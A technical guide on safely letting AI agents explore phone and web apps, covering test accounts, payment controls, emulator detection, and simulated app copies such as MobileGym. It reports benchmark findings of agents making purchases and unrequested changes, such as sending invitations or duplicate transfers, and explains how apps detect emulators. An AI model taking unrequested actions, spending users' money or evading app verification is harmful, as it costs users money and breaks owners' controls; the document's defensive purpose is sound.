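Official test environments have a limited life. Slack's full sandboxes last six months unless the developer extends them, and Slack archives basic ones after a month of inactivity. Nobody can open an archived sandbox, and Slack deletes it after three more months. Microsoft's sandboxes last up to 90 days and renew only while Microsoft sees valid development activity. A snapshot can easily outlive the workspace it is signed in to, so the developer should have a script that fills a new workspace with the same events, contacts and messages, as well as the one that rebuilds the phone.

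Creating a fresh account for every trial would keep changes made in one trial from carrying over to the next, but this is rarely possible. Slack allows ten new sandboxes in 30 days, so 200 trials with a new sandbox each would take 600 days. Facebook limits each app to ten test users, and in April 2026 it suspended the creation of new ones, calling the suspension temporary.

A copy of a production workspace is easier to renew, since each refresh overwrites it with current production data, but the refresh doesn't reproduce everything. Oracle's *Features Available for Limited Testing in Sandbox Accounts* notes that a refresh replaces real card numbers with test numbers and copies scheduled scripts without scheduling them. The administrator has to schedule the scripts again after each refresh, or an agent might conclude that an overnight job doesn't exist.

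Most explorers will have to reuse accounts, and each trial leaves something behind, such as a search history, a saved item or a used discount code. Before the first trial, the developer can record the account's contents, including events, contacts, cart and settings, then compare the account with that record after every few trials to see what to clean up. If nobody can undo a change, retiring the account is safer than letting the agent learn from it.

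An account also lasts longer if the agent first explores whatever it can clean up, such as events and labels, and leaves the free trial and the choice of a permanent username until the end. It can try "Delete account" last, when the account is due for retirement anyway.

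## Payment methods and purchases

A test account keeps the agent's orders out of the user's order history, but it doesn't prevent real charges. If the developer adds a real card so that the agent can see the checkout, any order the agent places is charged to that card.

### What a purchase sets in motion

Stripe's *Issuing transactions* describes the steps of a card payment. Stripe is a payment processor, meaning it handles card payments for merchants, and it also issues cards. When the agent taps "Pay", the merchant requests an authorization, and the card's issuer approves it and reserves the amount. The merchant then captures the payment, which means collecting the money, normally within 24 hours. Hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days.

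Loading a snapshot does not undo a purchase. The merchant still has an order to fulfil and the bank still has a debit to collect. For purchases inside an Android app, Google Play usually also has a record of what the account owns. After the snapshot loads, the agent may place the order again, as with the duplicated bank transfers described earlier.

A refund is a compensating action that the merchant has to agree to, and the user may not have a strong claim to one. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back If an AI Agent Makes a Financial Mistake?*, calls the legal protections murky. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents, records what each party saw. These records can help in a dispute, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) warns that they don't help when an agent buys something the user never approved.

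### Why the agent's caution is not enough

Wu and colleagues tested whether agents stop before spending money, using 14 high-risk tasks in MobileGym, whose imitation apps move no real funds. Seven were payment tasks, such as transferring money, linking a card and renewing a subscription. The other seven included closing an account, making a large transfer and deleting data in bulk.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the nine models, completed 64.3% of the payment tasks and 71.4% of the other tasks. The other eight models completed between 0% and 28.6% of the payment tasks. Wu and colleagues inspected the runs and found no explicit refusals. The smaller open-source models attempted the operations but failed, while the strongest models largely succeeded.

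The tasks instructed the models to pay, so completing them wasn't misbehaviour, and Wu and colleagues present the results as a measure of ability. But an exploring agent writes its own goals. If its prompt calls for tasks covering advanced features, as GUI-explorer's does, the agent could easily generate "upgrade to the paid version and see what it unlocks", and would then follow that goal as if the user had set it.

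The weaker models' low scores are not reassuring, because protection that depends on an agent's lack of skill disappears when someone installs a better model. Newer models may ask more often before paying, but they must first recognize that a tap costs money, which is hard in an unfamiliar app. A barrier outside the agent works even when the agent doesn't notice the payment.

### Test modes for the app's own developer

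Google, Apple and Stripe all let developers rehearse purchases without moving money. Each facility is for people who build or sell something through that company:

| Facility | Who can use it | What it imitates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play license testers | Google accounts that the app's developer lists | Approved, declined and delayed payments, disputed charges, renewals | Tax, a real bank's decision, real subscription periods |
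| Apple sandbox accounts | The developer's team, in its own apps | Renewals, interrupted and failed payments, refund requests | Real payment processing |
| Stripe sandboxes | Merchants and developers with a Stripe account | Declines, fraud blocks, disputes, refunds, bank confirmation | Card networks, banks, identity checks, and receipt emails unless someone sends them |

According to Google's *Test in-app billing with application licensing*, the developer adds testers in Play Console, the site for managing apps on Google Play. Testers go through the ordinary purchase screens, where a notice across the dialog marks the purchase as a test, and pay with one of several test cards. With one card, for example, the charge is always approved, and with another it is approved and then reversed as if the customer had disputed it.

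For test subscriptions, Google shortens a free trial to three minutes and a one-month billing period to five, and allows up to six renewals, so an agent can watch a subscription begin, renew and end in under an hour. A companion app called Play Billing Lab lets a tester use the same trial offer any number of times, so a developer exploring their own calendar app isn't limited to one trial per account. The agent's notes should leave out the shortened durations, because they would mislead a user into thinking the trial lasts three minutes.

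Real charges can still occur during testing. Google Play lets developers share unreleased versions of an app with selected people, but joining such a test doesn't make someone a license tester. RevenueCat's *Google Play Issues* describes developers who confused the two and paid with their own cards. If a device holds several Google accounts, the purchase is made with the account that downloaded the app. Play Billing Lab also has a setting that turns real payment methods back on, so the agent shouldn't have access to it.

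Apple lets a development team create up to 10,000 sandbox accounts, which can't buy anything on the real App Store. Apple's *Testing In-App Purchases with sandbox* states that these accounts don't work in another developer's apps. Clearing an account's purchase history makes it eligible for introductory offers again, which is useful between trials. When the tester signs in, the text "Environment: Sandbox" appears. If the text is missing, the purchase is about to go through the real store, so the program that relays the agent's taps should stop.

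Stripe's test mode covers checkouts outside the app stores, such as a shop's own website. The merchant's software identifies itself to Stripe with a key, and all payments made with a test key are simulated. An agent therefore can't make a live shop simulate a payment by typing a test card number. Stripe's *Testing use cases* states that these numbers are valid only in sandboxes, and *Testing* adds that Stripe's agreement with merchants prohibits testing in live mode with real card details.

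The tester decides the outcome of a payment in advance by choosing a test card number. Some numbers trigger 3D Secure, the step in which a bank asks the customer to confirm a payment, and Stripe has others that produce a chosen fraud-risk level. An agent can learn from these cards what a blocked payment looks like, but not whether a real bank would block its payments if it made six similar purchases in ten minutes.

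Tests in Stripe's sandboxes can also affect later tests that use the same card number, so Stripe recommends a different number for each independent test. Stripe's legacy test mode, which is older than the sandboxes, shares some settings with the live business. An agent exploring a merchant's Stripe dashboard in test mode could change how the shop takes real payments, so the merchant should give the agent a sandbox and no access to live mode.

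### Exploring another company's app

When an agent is learning a shopping or calendar app that another company owns, no test mode is available. The simplest way to prevent purchases is to keep every payment method off the account. The agent can then fill a cart and usually reach the card form, but not the order confirmation, delivery tracking or returns. If the app requires a card to start a free trial, the agent can't reach the paid features either. An account without a card can still incur costs if the merchant offers cash on delivery or payment at the hotel.

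A virtual card, a card number that the issuer can limit or cancel separately, lets the agent make real purchases. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes such cards for businesses and platforms that apply for them. The developer can cap each charge or the monthly total, allow only certain types of merchant, or make the card single-use. Setting the cap explicitly is important because a new Stripe card otherwise allows $500 a day.

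Spending can exceed these caps. Stripe's monthly totals can lag by up to 30 seconds, according to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*. If two emulators share a card with a $20 monthly cap and each makes a $15 purchase within a few seconds, both charges could go through. Giving each emulator its own card prevents this. Merchants can also add tips and fees after the issuer approves a payment, and the limits don't apply when they capture it.

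A merchant can charge a single-use card more than once. In an example from Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, a merchant charges $15 to a card, and Stripe cancels the card. The merchant then submits a "force post", a charge without an authorization, for another $5. Card network rules require Stripe to process it, so the owner is charged $20 in total and may have to file a dispute to recover the $5.

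A capped card limits how much of the user's money an agent can spend, but if the agent buys a $4 item that nobody wants, the shop still has to pack and ship it. The cap also prevents the agent from exploring more expensive purchases beyond the point where the payment is declined.

Another approach is to stop the agent just before the final confirmation, as Orsini and colleagues did in their tests. The relaying program has to identify that screen. This is feasible for Google Play purchases, since the store's purchase dialog looks much the same in every app. On other checkouts the last button may be labelled "Continue", and an app with one-tap ordering has no separate confirmation. Stopping there also keeps the agent from exploring what happens after payment, including how to cancel, which users often need help with.

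Human approval is more practical for payments than for exploration in general, because an agent reaches payment screens far less often than ordinary buttons. The person should see the merchant, the amount and any renewal date before the agent taps. Stripe can send each charge to the developer's software to approve or decline, but by default it waits only two seconds before applying the card's rules. Since few people can answer that fast, the software should decline the charge, alert a person, and let the agent try again if the person agrees. The agent still won't explore anything that the person considers too expensive.

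For most apps, it is probably best to use an account with no payment method. If the screens after a purchase matter, a person can approve one purchase and pay for it with a capped card.

### Charges without an obvious purchase

An agent can incur a cost without reaching a checkout. The most common case is a free trial that becomes a paid subscription unless the customer opts out, which Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) calls a free-to-pay conversion. The US rule on negative option offers dates from 1973 and doesn't cover these conversions, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. The Federal Trade Commission restarted work on a broader rule in March 2026.

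If the virtual phone is signed in to the user's Google account, Google Play can charge the card stored there, and a signed-in browser may fill in a saved card on any website. Before saving a snapshot, the developer should open the payment settings in both the store and the browser and check that neither has a saved payment method.

Some purchases happen outside the app being explored. Google Play can offer an app's products on the app's store page and in Gemini, Google's AI assistant, where a purchase sheet opens within the conversation. A stop rule that covers only the explored app would miss both.

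With carrier billing, a mobile operator adds purchases to the phone bill, so an account with no card can still spend money. Emulators normally have no SIM card, so they avoid this problem. On a physical test phone, the developer should remove the SIM or ask the operator to block these charges.

Cloud services often charge by use. An agent exploring a hosting company's control panel might start a server at $2 an hour and leave it running. If it does this at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, the server will have run for 64 hours and cost $128. Budget alerts often only send a message, so a prepaid balance or a hard spending limit is safer where the company offers one.

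Payment plans commit the user to more than the first charge. Suppose an agent subscribes to the calendar app for a year, in 12 monthly payments of $12. Once Google has taken the first payment, the user can't cancel the other 11, which come to $132. Prepaid plans are a better choice for exploration because they expire on their own.

### A 14-day trial, followed through

Suppose the calendar app offers a 14-day free trial and then costs $12 a month. The agent explores it on a virtual phone signed in to the user's own Google account, which has a card on file.

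1. On 4 January 2027, the agent taps "Start free trial" and confirms. Google charges nothing. The explorer loads its snapshot, and the phone shows the free version again.
2. On 5 January, the developer deletes the virtual phone. The subscription continues, because removing an app doesn't cancel it. MobiSystems' *How do I cancel my trial/subscription?*, an app maker's help page, warns customers that they will still pay at the end of the trial and in each later billing cycle.
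3. On 16 January, Google may place a hold on the card, since it can do so up to 48 hours before a renewal.
4. On 18 January, the trial ends and Google charges $12. It charges $12 more on 18 February and again on 18 March.
5. On 20 March, the user notices the charges and cancels. The exploration has cost $36, and the subscription runs until 18 April.

The result depends on which payment method the account had:

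| Payment method on the account | 18 January | 18 February and 18 March | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary card | $12 | $24 | $36 |
| Single-use virtual card | $12 | Declined | $12 |
| Virtual card capped at $5 per charge | Declined | Declined | $0 |
| None, if the app requires one for the trial | No trial | No trial | $0 |

The single-use card is still active on 18 January because starting the trial didn't use it up. Many merchants check a new card by authorizing a dollar or less and never capturing it, which Stripe doesn't count as a payment. If the account has a backup payment method, Google may charge it when the virtual card fails, which could bring the total back to $36.

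Cancelling on 4 January would have prevented every charge. The subscription belongs to the Google account, so the developer can cancel it from any device signed in to that account, even after the restore. Each session should end with a check of the account's subscriptions page.

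## Apps that detect emulators or refuse to run in them

Most of the precautions so far depend on the app running in an emulator. Some commercial apps detect emulators and refuse to run in them, largely because fraudsters, cheating gamers and people who create fake accounts in bulk use them. The check also blocks agents that are only exploring the app.

### How an app recognizes a virtual phone

Android lets an app read basic facts about the phone, and several of them can give an emulator away:

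- **Hardware identifiers.** An app can read the manufacturer, the model and the name of the hardware. Google's emulator has a hardware name of its own that no phone on sale uses.
- **Sensors.** A phone in somebody's hand constantly registers small movements. An emulator may lack a sensor or report a value that never changes.
- **The system image.** Emulator images are often builds for developers. Some allow root access, which phone makers normally block.

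None of these signs is conclusive, since a real phone lying on a table hardly moves either. Fraud-detection companies therefore combine many signals. Verisoul, for example, collects signs of emulators and records whether the device has a proxy configured, so the recording proxy described earlier could make a test phone look more suspicious.

Attestation provides stronger evidence. Secure hardware inside the phone signs a statement about the operating system that the phone started, using a key that Google supplied. An ordinary emulator has no such hardware. Android Developers' *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains that since May 2025, Google's Play Integrity API has required this hardware-backed evidence for its verdicts on phones with Android 13 or later. The API is a service that app developers can use to check a device, and it works roughly as follows:

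1. At an important moment, such as a login or a money transfer, the app requests an integrity token. It attaches a code derived from the action it wants to protect.
2. Google evaluates the device, the app and the account, and produces a verdict.
3. The app's own server reads the verdict. It first checks that the code matches and that the verdict is recent.
4. The server decides whether to go ahead.

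The verdict on the device consists of labels, which Android Developers' *Integrity verdicts* defines:

| Label | What it means | Can an emulator get it? |
|---|---|---|
| `MEETS_DEVICE_INTEGRITY` | A genuine, certified Android device. From Android 13, hardware must prove that it runs a certified system from its manufacturer | No |
| `MEETS_STRONG_INTEGRITY` (optional) | From Android 13, the same, with security updates from the last year | No |
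| `MEETS_BASIC_INTEGRITY` (optional) | A device that passes basic checks but may run a modified system | Not from Android 13, where it indicates a physical device |
| `MEETS_VIRTUAL_INTEGRITY` | An emulator that passes Google's checks | Only Google Play Games on PC |
| Blank | Signs of attack, root access, or an emulator that fails the checks | This is the usual result |

Android Developers' *Integrity protection for Google Play Games on PC* limits the virtual label to Google Play Games on PC, Google's program for playing Android games on a computer, so an emulator running the calendar app would get a blank device verdict. If Google doesn't trust the device enough, it may also not evaluate whether the app is the genuine version or whether the account got it from Google Play.

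### What the app does with the result

The Play Integrity API doesn't block anything itself. Each developer chooses the response, and an exploring agent can easily misread it:

| Response | What the agent sees | What may go wrong in its notes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to start | An error message, or the app closes | There is nothing to record |
| Blocked login | The sign-in form and any public pages | The notes cover only signed-out screens |
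| Captcha | A puzzle meant to tell people from programs | The agent records the puzzle as a normal step |
| Extra verification | A request for a code | The agent expects a code at every login |
| Missing feature | No transfer button, or one that fails | The agent concludes that the app can't transfer money |
| Silent risk scoring | Nothing unusual | The notes are correct, but the account may run into trouble later |

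According to BlackBerry's documentation, its security software for company apps can include a Play Integrity check, and an app with the check enabled can't run in an emulator because attestation fails during setup. The Android Developers site describes milder responses. A developer might ask for more verification when somebody creates an account on a less trusted device, or group players with such devices on one game server. An agent on that server would see the real game, but not the opponents that most users meet.

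Silent scoring is the hardest to notice. *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* (Elliott and Lynch, 2025) advises developers to collect verdicts without acting on them at first, compare them with known abuse, and then introduce restrictions gradually. An app that works in an emulator in March might therefore start refusing to run there in April, even if the explorer hasn't changed. By then, the service may have recorded a month of suspicious logins for the test account.

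Many well-known apps do run in emulators, including those in *MAS-Bench*, so it is worth trying an app in one before assuming it won't run.

### Xiaomi's pool of real phones

The phone maker Xiaomi instead trained its own screen agent mainly on physical devices. Cao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, argue that emulator detection is so common in mainstream commercial apps that many of them can't run reliably on virtual devices, though they don't give a figure. Their main environment consists of hundreds of physical phones and dozens of tablets, and they use hundreds of sandboxes, or virtual instances, as a supplement.

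The phones cover the 100 most heavily used commercial apps, and tablets and in-car screens cover another 20 designed for them. The devices come from nearly ten brands because the same app can look different from one brand to another. The sandboxes handle apps that run stably on virtual devices and have only mild account checks. They also handle experiments in which every run must start from the same page, cached data and account state, which is difficult to arrange on a phone.

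Real phones are less dependable than virtual ones. A phone may go offline, lose its login, or trigger a service's fraud controls and have to rest for a while. Cao and colleagues deal with this through a scheduler called Device-Pull:

1. Each phone has a profile listing its installed apps, available accounts, screen size and current risk level. The software updates the profile continuously.
2. When a phone is idle, it requests a task from the queue.
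3. The scheduler assigns a task only if the phone's current state meets the task's requirements.
4. The software carries out the task, records every screenshot and action, and releases the phone.

Suppose a task requires a signed-in calendar account. A scheduler that assigns tasks in advance might leave the task waiting for a phone whose login expired ten minutes ago. With Device-Pull, that phone can't take the task, so it goes to one that is still signed in.

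Maintainers can view a phone's screen in a browser and operate it by hand to renew a login or deal with a verification page. More than fifty causes of interruption are grouped into 14 types, such as captchas, password requests and payment authentication, and the model was trained on about 5,000 examples. For most of these types, the model is supposed to stop and hand control to the user. That is a sensible rule for an explorer too, especially as emulators rarely produce these screens.

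### What the scores can and can't show

Cao and colleagues tested the agent on RealMobile, their own set of 100 tasks in 14 live apps on physical phones, and on AndroidWorld, whose apps run in an emulator. The table gives the share of tasks that their model and some others completed:

| Model | RealMobile | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-GUI-0 | 72.0% | 78.9% |
| Seed 1.8 | 65.0% | 70.7% |
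| MAI-UI-8B | 33.0% | 70.7% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B | 21.0% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | Not reported |

The difference of 6.9 percentage points in the first row does not measure how much performance drops when an agent moves from an emulator to a real phone, because the two tests also differ in their apps, tasks and scoring methods. For example, more than half of the RealMobile tasks involve several apps. Measuring the drop from emulator to phone would require the same agent to do the same tasks in the same apps on both kinds of device, which is impossible for apps that refuse to run in emulators.

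Cao and colleagues take results like the larger drops for MAI-UI-8B and UI-Venus as a sign that training on emulators and recorded examples transfers poorly to real phones. They may be right, but Xiaomi's model had also practised on many of the apps in the test, including Weibo, Bilibili and QQ Music, so familiarity with these apps could explain much of its lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, scored higher still.

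### What a real phone gives up

RealMobile uses test accounts and stops each payment task at the final confirmation page, but some of its tasks still reach real people. In one, the agent has to like the latest posts of Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder, on four services. In another, it has to send him a private message. If the agent messages the wrong person, it scores zero, but the message has already been sent.

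Replacing the emulator with a phone also removes several protections on the device. Without full snapshots, the explorer can't start every trial from the same state. The phone has a real camera and microphone, and may have a real SIM card. On a home network, it may also reach printers and other devices. Xiaomi's 100 apps include Mi Home, which controls household appliances, and an agent exploring it could turn off a real heater linked to the app.

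The explorer may also lose its best way of noticing hidden changes, because comparing an app's database before and after a trial generally requires root access. Getting root access on a physical phone usually means modifying the system, and the phone may then fail the check that made a physical phone necessary. On an unmodified phone, the explorer has to rely mostly on screenshots.

A genuine phone can also accumulate a history. Developers can ask Google how many integrity tokens their app has requested on a phone in the past hour. If an explorer runs 15 four-minute trials an hour, and the app requests a token at each launch and each login, the app makes 30 requests an hour. That is in the third of four activity levels for the API's standard requests. Elliott and Lynch describe unusually high activity as a possible sign of automated traffic.

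Another feature, device recall, lets a developer attach up to three yes-or-no marks to a phone that persist even after an app reinstall or a factory reset. If a service marks a spare phone for abuse during an exploration, the mark could affect whoever uses the phone next.

### The Doubao phone

A genuine phone doesn't guarantee access either, because a service may block the agent rather than the device. The best-documented case began on 1 December 2025, when the Nubia M153 phone went on sale to developers and industry professionals. It came with Doubao, an AI assistant from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Lv, Li and Zheng report in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that the assistant could read the screen and simulate taps because it had a permission normally reserved for the phone maker's own system software.

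Two days later, users reported that the messaging app WeChat had logged them out after the assistant tried to operate it, with a message about "an abnormality in the login environment". Two banks' apps showed warnings asking users to turn the assistant off. WeChat said that it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security controls.

Other apps soon caused similar trouble. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) reported blocked logins at Taobao and other apps owned by Alibaba. 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026), a retrospective by a Chinese technology outlet, also reported repeated human-verification prompts and crashes. ByteDance disabled the assistant's control of WeChat and later limited its use in financial and gaming apps, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2025).

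In September 2026, ByteDance released a consumer version and a procedure that lets developers refuse automated operation of a whole app, or only of certain pages or actions. During a 30-day notice period, the assistant could operate only apps whose developers had agreed. Since then, ByteDance has gradually been letting it operate apps whose developers haven't refused. By 14 October, developers had refused automated operation for 155 apps, including WeChat, Taobao, the payment app Alipay and the apps of several banks. People can still use these apps by hand on the same phone.

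One bank's representative told reporters that the bank worried about the safety of customers' money, leaks of sensitive data and unclear liability, according to FintecDaily's *豆包手机想替你管钱包，多家银行说“不”* (2026). Competition probably matters as well, since the companies behind the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi also refused, and they have their own products to protect.

The case is good evidence that running on a real phone doesn't prevent restrictions, but what triggers them is unclear. Most of the early reports came from users, and WeChat denied singling out the phone. In September 2026, owners of the newer Doubao phone, the NaviX Ultra, reported being logged out of the game Honor of Kings. ByteDance's team said the assistant hadn't operated the game, and Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone Assistant* (2026) describes the cause as unconfirmed. The game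 may have reacted to the phone's unusual software rather than to an agent's taps. The reports describe forced logouts and blocked logins, not permanent bans, but even a temporary lockout from a user's main messaging account is serious.

### What an explorer can do

An app may block emulators only to stop fraud or cheating, so the block doesn't necessarily mean the app's developer prohibits agents. The terms of service may settle whether agents are allowed. The explorer's developer shouldn't disguise the emulator or have the agent solve a captcha. Under a Chinese standards committee's guidelines, agents must not bypass other apps' verification by simulating a user.

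**Permission from the app's owner** is the best option where available, because it can restore the full containment of an emulator. The owner can supply a test build without the device check, ideally connected to a test server. Owners can also create Play Integrity tests in Play Console. Getting permission is realistic for a company exploring its own app or a supplier's, but an individual user is unlikely to get a test build from a bank.

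**A spare physical phone with a test account** is suitable if the app's terms allow automated use and the device check is the only obstacle. The phone should have its original system, no personal accounts, and no SIM card unless the app needs one. It should be on a guest network and not linked to any household devices. When the agent reaches a captcha or an identity check, it should stop and wait for a person. Since nobody can restore the phone completely, the agent should leave irreversible actions until last, and a person should approve them.

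**Leaving the app out** is the right choice when its owner has refused automated operation, as the owners of the 155 apps did for Doubao, ByteDance's assistant. The refusals formally apply only to Doubao, but a developer who explores one of those apps with a different agent can expect similar objections. The agent can still read the app's public help pages, and the user can do the task by hand. For a banking app that the user opens twice a month, that takes a few minutes, far less time than sorting out a locked account.

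## Simulated copies of apps

If the agent explores a simulated copy of the calendar app, everything it can change is inside the recovery boundary, so loading the saved state undoes all five of its actions. The invitation is only a message in a simulated inbox, and the free trial is only a field with an end date.

### How MobileGym stores its state

Wu and colleagues built MobileGym, a web page that looks and behaves like an Android phone, for testing and training phone agents. Twelve of its 28 apps imitate everyday services such as WeChat, Alipay, Spotify, eBay and Reddit, and the other 16 are system apps such as Settings and Calendar. The agent gets only screenshots. The data behind them has three parts:

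1. World data is public content such as posts and products. The 12 everyday apps hold more than 190,000 such items, and the agent can't change them.
2. Runtime state is a much smaller layer with whatever the agent can change in the apps, such as the user's profile and settings. Everything the agent does in an app writes to this layer.
3. System state covers the phone itself, including its battery, network and settings. Turning on airplane mode also turns off Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile data, as on a real phone.

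MobileGym draws a screen by overlaying the runtime state on the world data. If the agent likes a post, MobileGym records the like in the runtime state, leaves the stored post unchanged, and shows the two together on the screen.

A program can write everything the agent is able to change into one record in JSON, a format for structured text. The record stays small because it leaves out the world data. It has four uses:

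- **Saving.** The program stores the record as a file.
- **Resetting.** The program loads a record into the memory that the apps read from, which takes milliseconds. Refreshing the web page isn't enough, because it works like restarting a phone and keeps the user's data.
- **Copying.** Several simulated phones can load the same record. Each has its own imitation of the server, so parallel trials can't interfere with one another as they do when emulators share an account.
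- **Comparing.** The program checks the record from before a run against the one from after it.

### Comparing the records before and after

Suppose an agent's task is to move a team lunch from 12 to 13 January. An invented and much shortened record might look like this at the start:

```json
{
  "calendar": {
    "events": {
      "e1": {"title": "Team lunch", "date": "2027-01-12", "guests": []},
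      "e2": {"title": "Dentist", "date": "2027-01-14", "guests": []}
    },
    "cloud_sync": false
  },
  "mail": {"sent": []}
}
```

When the agent stops, the record looks like this:

```json
{
  "calendar": {
    "events": {
      "e1": {"title": "Team lunch", "date": "2027-01-13", "guests": ["Priya"]},
      "e2": {"title": "Dentist", "date": "2027-01-14", "guests": []}
    },
    "cloud_sync": false
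  },
  "mail": {"sent": [{"to": "Priya", "subject": "Invitation: Team lunch"}]}
}
```

The last screenshot shows the month view with the lunch on the right day, so the run looks successful. A field-by-field comparison finds three changes:

| Field | Before | After | Permitted by the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of e1 | 12 January | 13 January | Yes |
| Guests of e1 | None | Priya | No |
| Sent mail | Empty | One invitation | No |

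While editing the event, the agent tapped a suggested guest, so saving the event sent that guest an invitation. The task's author only has to list the permitted changes, and the program reports every other change as an unexpected side effect.

This matters because nobody can list every possible mistake in advance. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents that add unrequested items to a cart or sign up for unrequested services, and recommends a separate check for such actions. Screenshots are a weaker basis for that check. Wu and colleagues reviewed 118 real-phone runs by hand and found that Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.4 had each misjudged 12 from the screenshots, though not all the same ones.

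An exploring agent has no assigned task, so every change is worth noting. MobileGym can supply a record of the app's state with each screenshot. The agent can compare these records after every tap and link each change to the action that caused it, even when the screen looks the same.

Comparing only the first and last records misses anything the agent did and then reversed. If it turned cloud sync on and then off, the two records would match, although the real app might have uploaded the calendar in between. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on computers and phones, partly addresses this problem with imitation apps that also log events such as submitted orders and transfers. The log can also reveal duplicates. In the imitation bank, an agent submitted the same transfer twice.

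Some unrequested changes are harmless, such as a new entry in the search history, so someone has to decide which ones count as failures. *OpenMobile-2* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a phone agent's training run succeed despite harmless extra changes, but its reported scores only count a run as successful if it makes no extra changes at all.

### How often agents change something else

Wu and colleagues used this comparison on nine models, each attempting 256 tasks:

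| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with an unexpected change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 5.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 45.7% | 14.5% |
| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 20.0% | 12.6% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 15.4% | 7.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think | 15.1% | 14.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 13.8% | 11.0% |
| Step-GUI-4B | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 9.4% | 10.0% |

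The side-effect rate doesn't fall steadily as models become more capable. The two most capable models had the lowest rates, but the third most capable, Qwen3.6-Plus, had the highest, with unexpected changes in 37 of its 256 runs. GUI-Owl and Step-GUI completed similar shares of the tasks, but GUI-Owl's rate was nearly twice as high.

A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is careful, because a weak model may get stuck before it reaches anything it could change. The rate also doesn't reflect severity, so a changed display setting counts as much as a message to the wrong person.

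Developers can use the comparison to train agents as well as test them. Wu and colleagues, in their training runs, cut the reward by a fifth when an agent reached its goal but also changed something else.

A simulated copy is also a good place to vet an explorer before it gets a test account on a real service. The developer can let the explorer run freely, then check the list of changes for messages, purchases and deletions. MobileGym also has a machine-readable map of each app's screens and the links between them, so the developer can count how many screens the explorer found.

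### Memory and start-up time

One simulated phone needs about 400 MB of memory and starts in about three seconds. Wu and colleagues ran 256 of them on a single server, using about 100 GB of memory and less than 10% of its processor capacity, and finished their 256-task test in about six minutes. The same number of emulators would need more than a terabyte of memory. The program code takes up about 50 MB of disk space, or 1.5 GB with images and other content.

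Resets therefore take little time. Restarting the simulated phone before each of 200 trials would take 10 minutes in total, and loading a saved record is faster still.

### Larger collections, and why researchers build them

Yan and colleagues extended MobileGym into MobileGym++, adding 35 imitations of commercial apps, including Taobao, Weibo, Slack and Google Drive, for a total of 63 apps. The new apps have 1.48 times as many possible actions and 1.91 times as many links between pages as MobileGym's 12 everyday apps.

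The copy of each new app began as a written specification of the app's data, pages and actions. An entry for "Add to cart", for example, states that the item is added to the cart and explains how to check this. Reviewers then compared the copy with the live app and corrected it, and a program replayed the main procedures to confirm that each one changed the data as specified.

MobileGym++ also connects its apps, so an agent can copy text from one app to another, share content, or go from a shop to a payment app. In one task, the agent has to buy an insulated flask on the imitation Taobao, choose the address marked "School", and pay in instalments. It can place the order repeatedly without spending real money.

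OS-Omni applies the same idea to Windows, macOS, Ubuntu, iOS, Android and the web. Shen and colleagues wrote 18 "Open" apps, including OpenShop, OpenBank, OpenTrip and OpenMail, and 180 of the test's 300 tasks use them. Each app starts from fixed data and stores its records on the device or virtual machine, so a restore can't leave it out of sync with a remote server.

Apps whose behavior depends on dates also have a fixed "today". In OpenBank it is always 1 June 2026, so a transfer due on 2 June is still pending at the start.

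Feng and colleagues built a third collection, AppSim-Bench, with 557 tasks in 17 imitations of apps such as WhatsApp, Uber Eats and Booking.com.

The builders give similar reasons for avoiding live services. Yan and colleagues cite the difficulty of logging in and resetting, and side effects that nobody can reverse. Shen and colleagues chose OpenShop over real shops to avoid collecting personal data, handling payments, making real purchases and risking accounts. They also wanted a test that wouldn't change whenever a company changed its website. Exploring agents face most of the same problems, although a frozen copy may not match the current app that an agent will later have to use.

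### What the copies leave out

According to Wu and colleagues, MobileGym imitates what an agent sees and does, and makes no attempt to reproduce the services behind the apps. Advertisements, pop-ups and feeds are part of the stored data. Each copy covers an app's main everyday uses, and some layouts, animations and icons differ from the original. Their list of omissions matters more to an explorer than to someone comparing agents:

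| Missing from the copy | What an explorer might fail to learn |
|---|---|
| Live recommendations | The first item in a feed may be different on the next visit |
| Fraud checks | A login from a new phone may require a code |
| Delays | A payment may take a minute to appear, and tapping again may pay twice |
| Changes in server policy | A 14-day trial may now last seven days |
| Rarer features | The feature exists at all |

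An experimenter can add some of these by hand, such as a pop-up at a chosen moment, but must know about them first. Even the imitation of Android's Settings app is partial. Its data defines 623 pages, but an agent can reach only 135 of them, and 46 of those are placeholders with no controls.

Leaving things out of a simulated app doesn't always make it worse for training a model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, trained a small model in full and reduced versions of MobileGym and tested it in the full one. After training in the full version, the model completed 51.6% of the tasks. Removing records that a task didn't need, such as unrelated alarms, lowered this to between 47.3% and 49.7%. Removing unneeded functions raised it to 56.1%, apparently because the model no longer practised long detours through them.

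That result doesn't apply to exploration, where the agent should learn even the functions a task doesn't need. Cutting too much can also harm training. Microsoft reports that training on shallow copies of websites made a model worse, while deeper copies of the same sites made it better.

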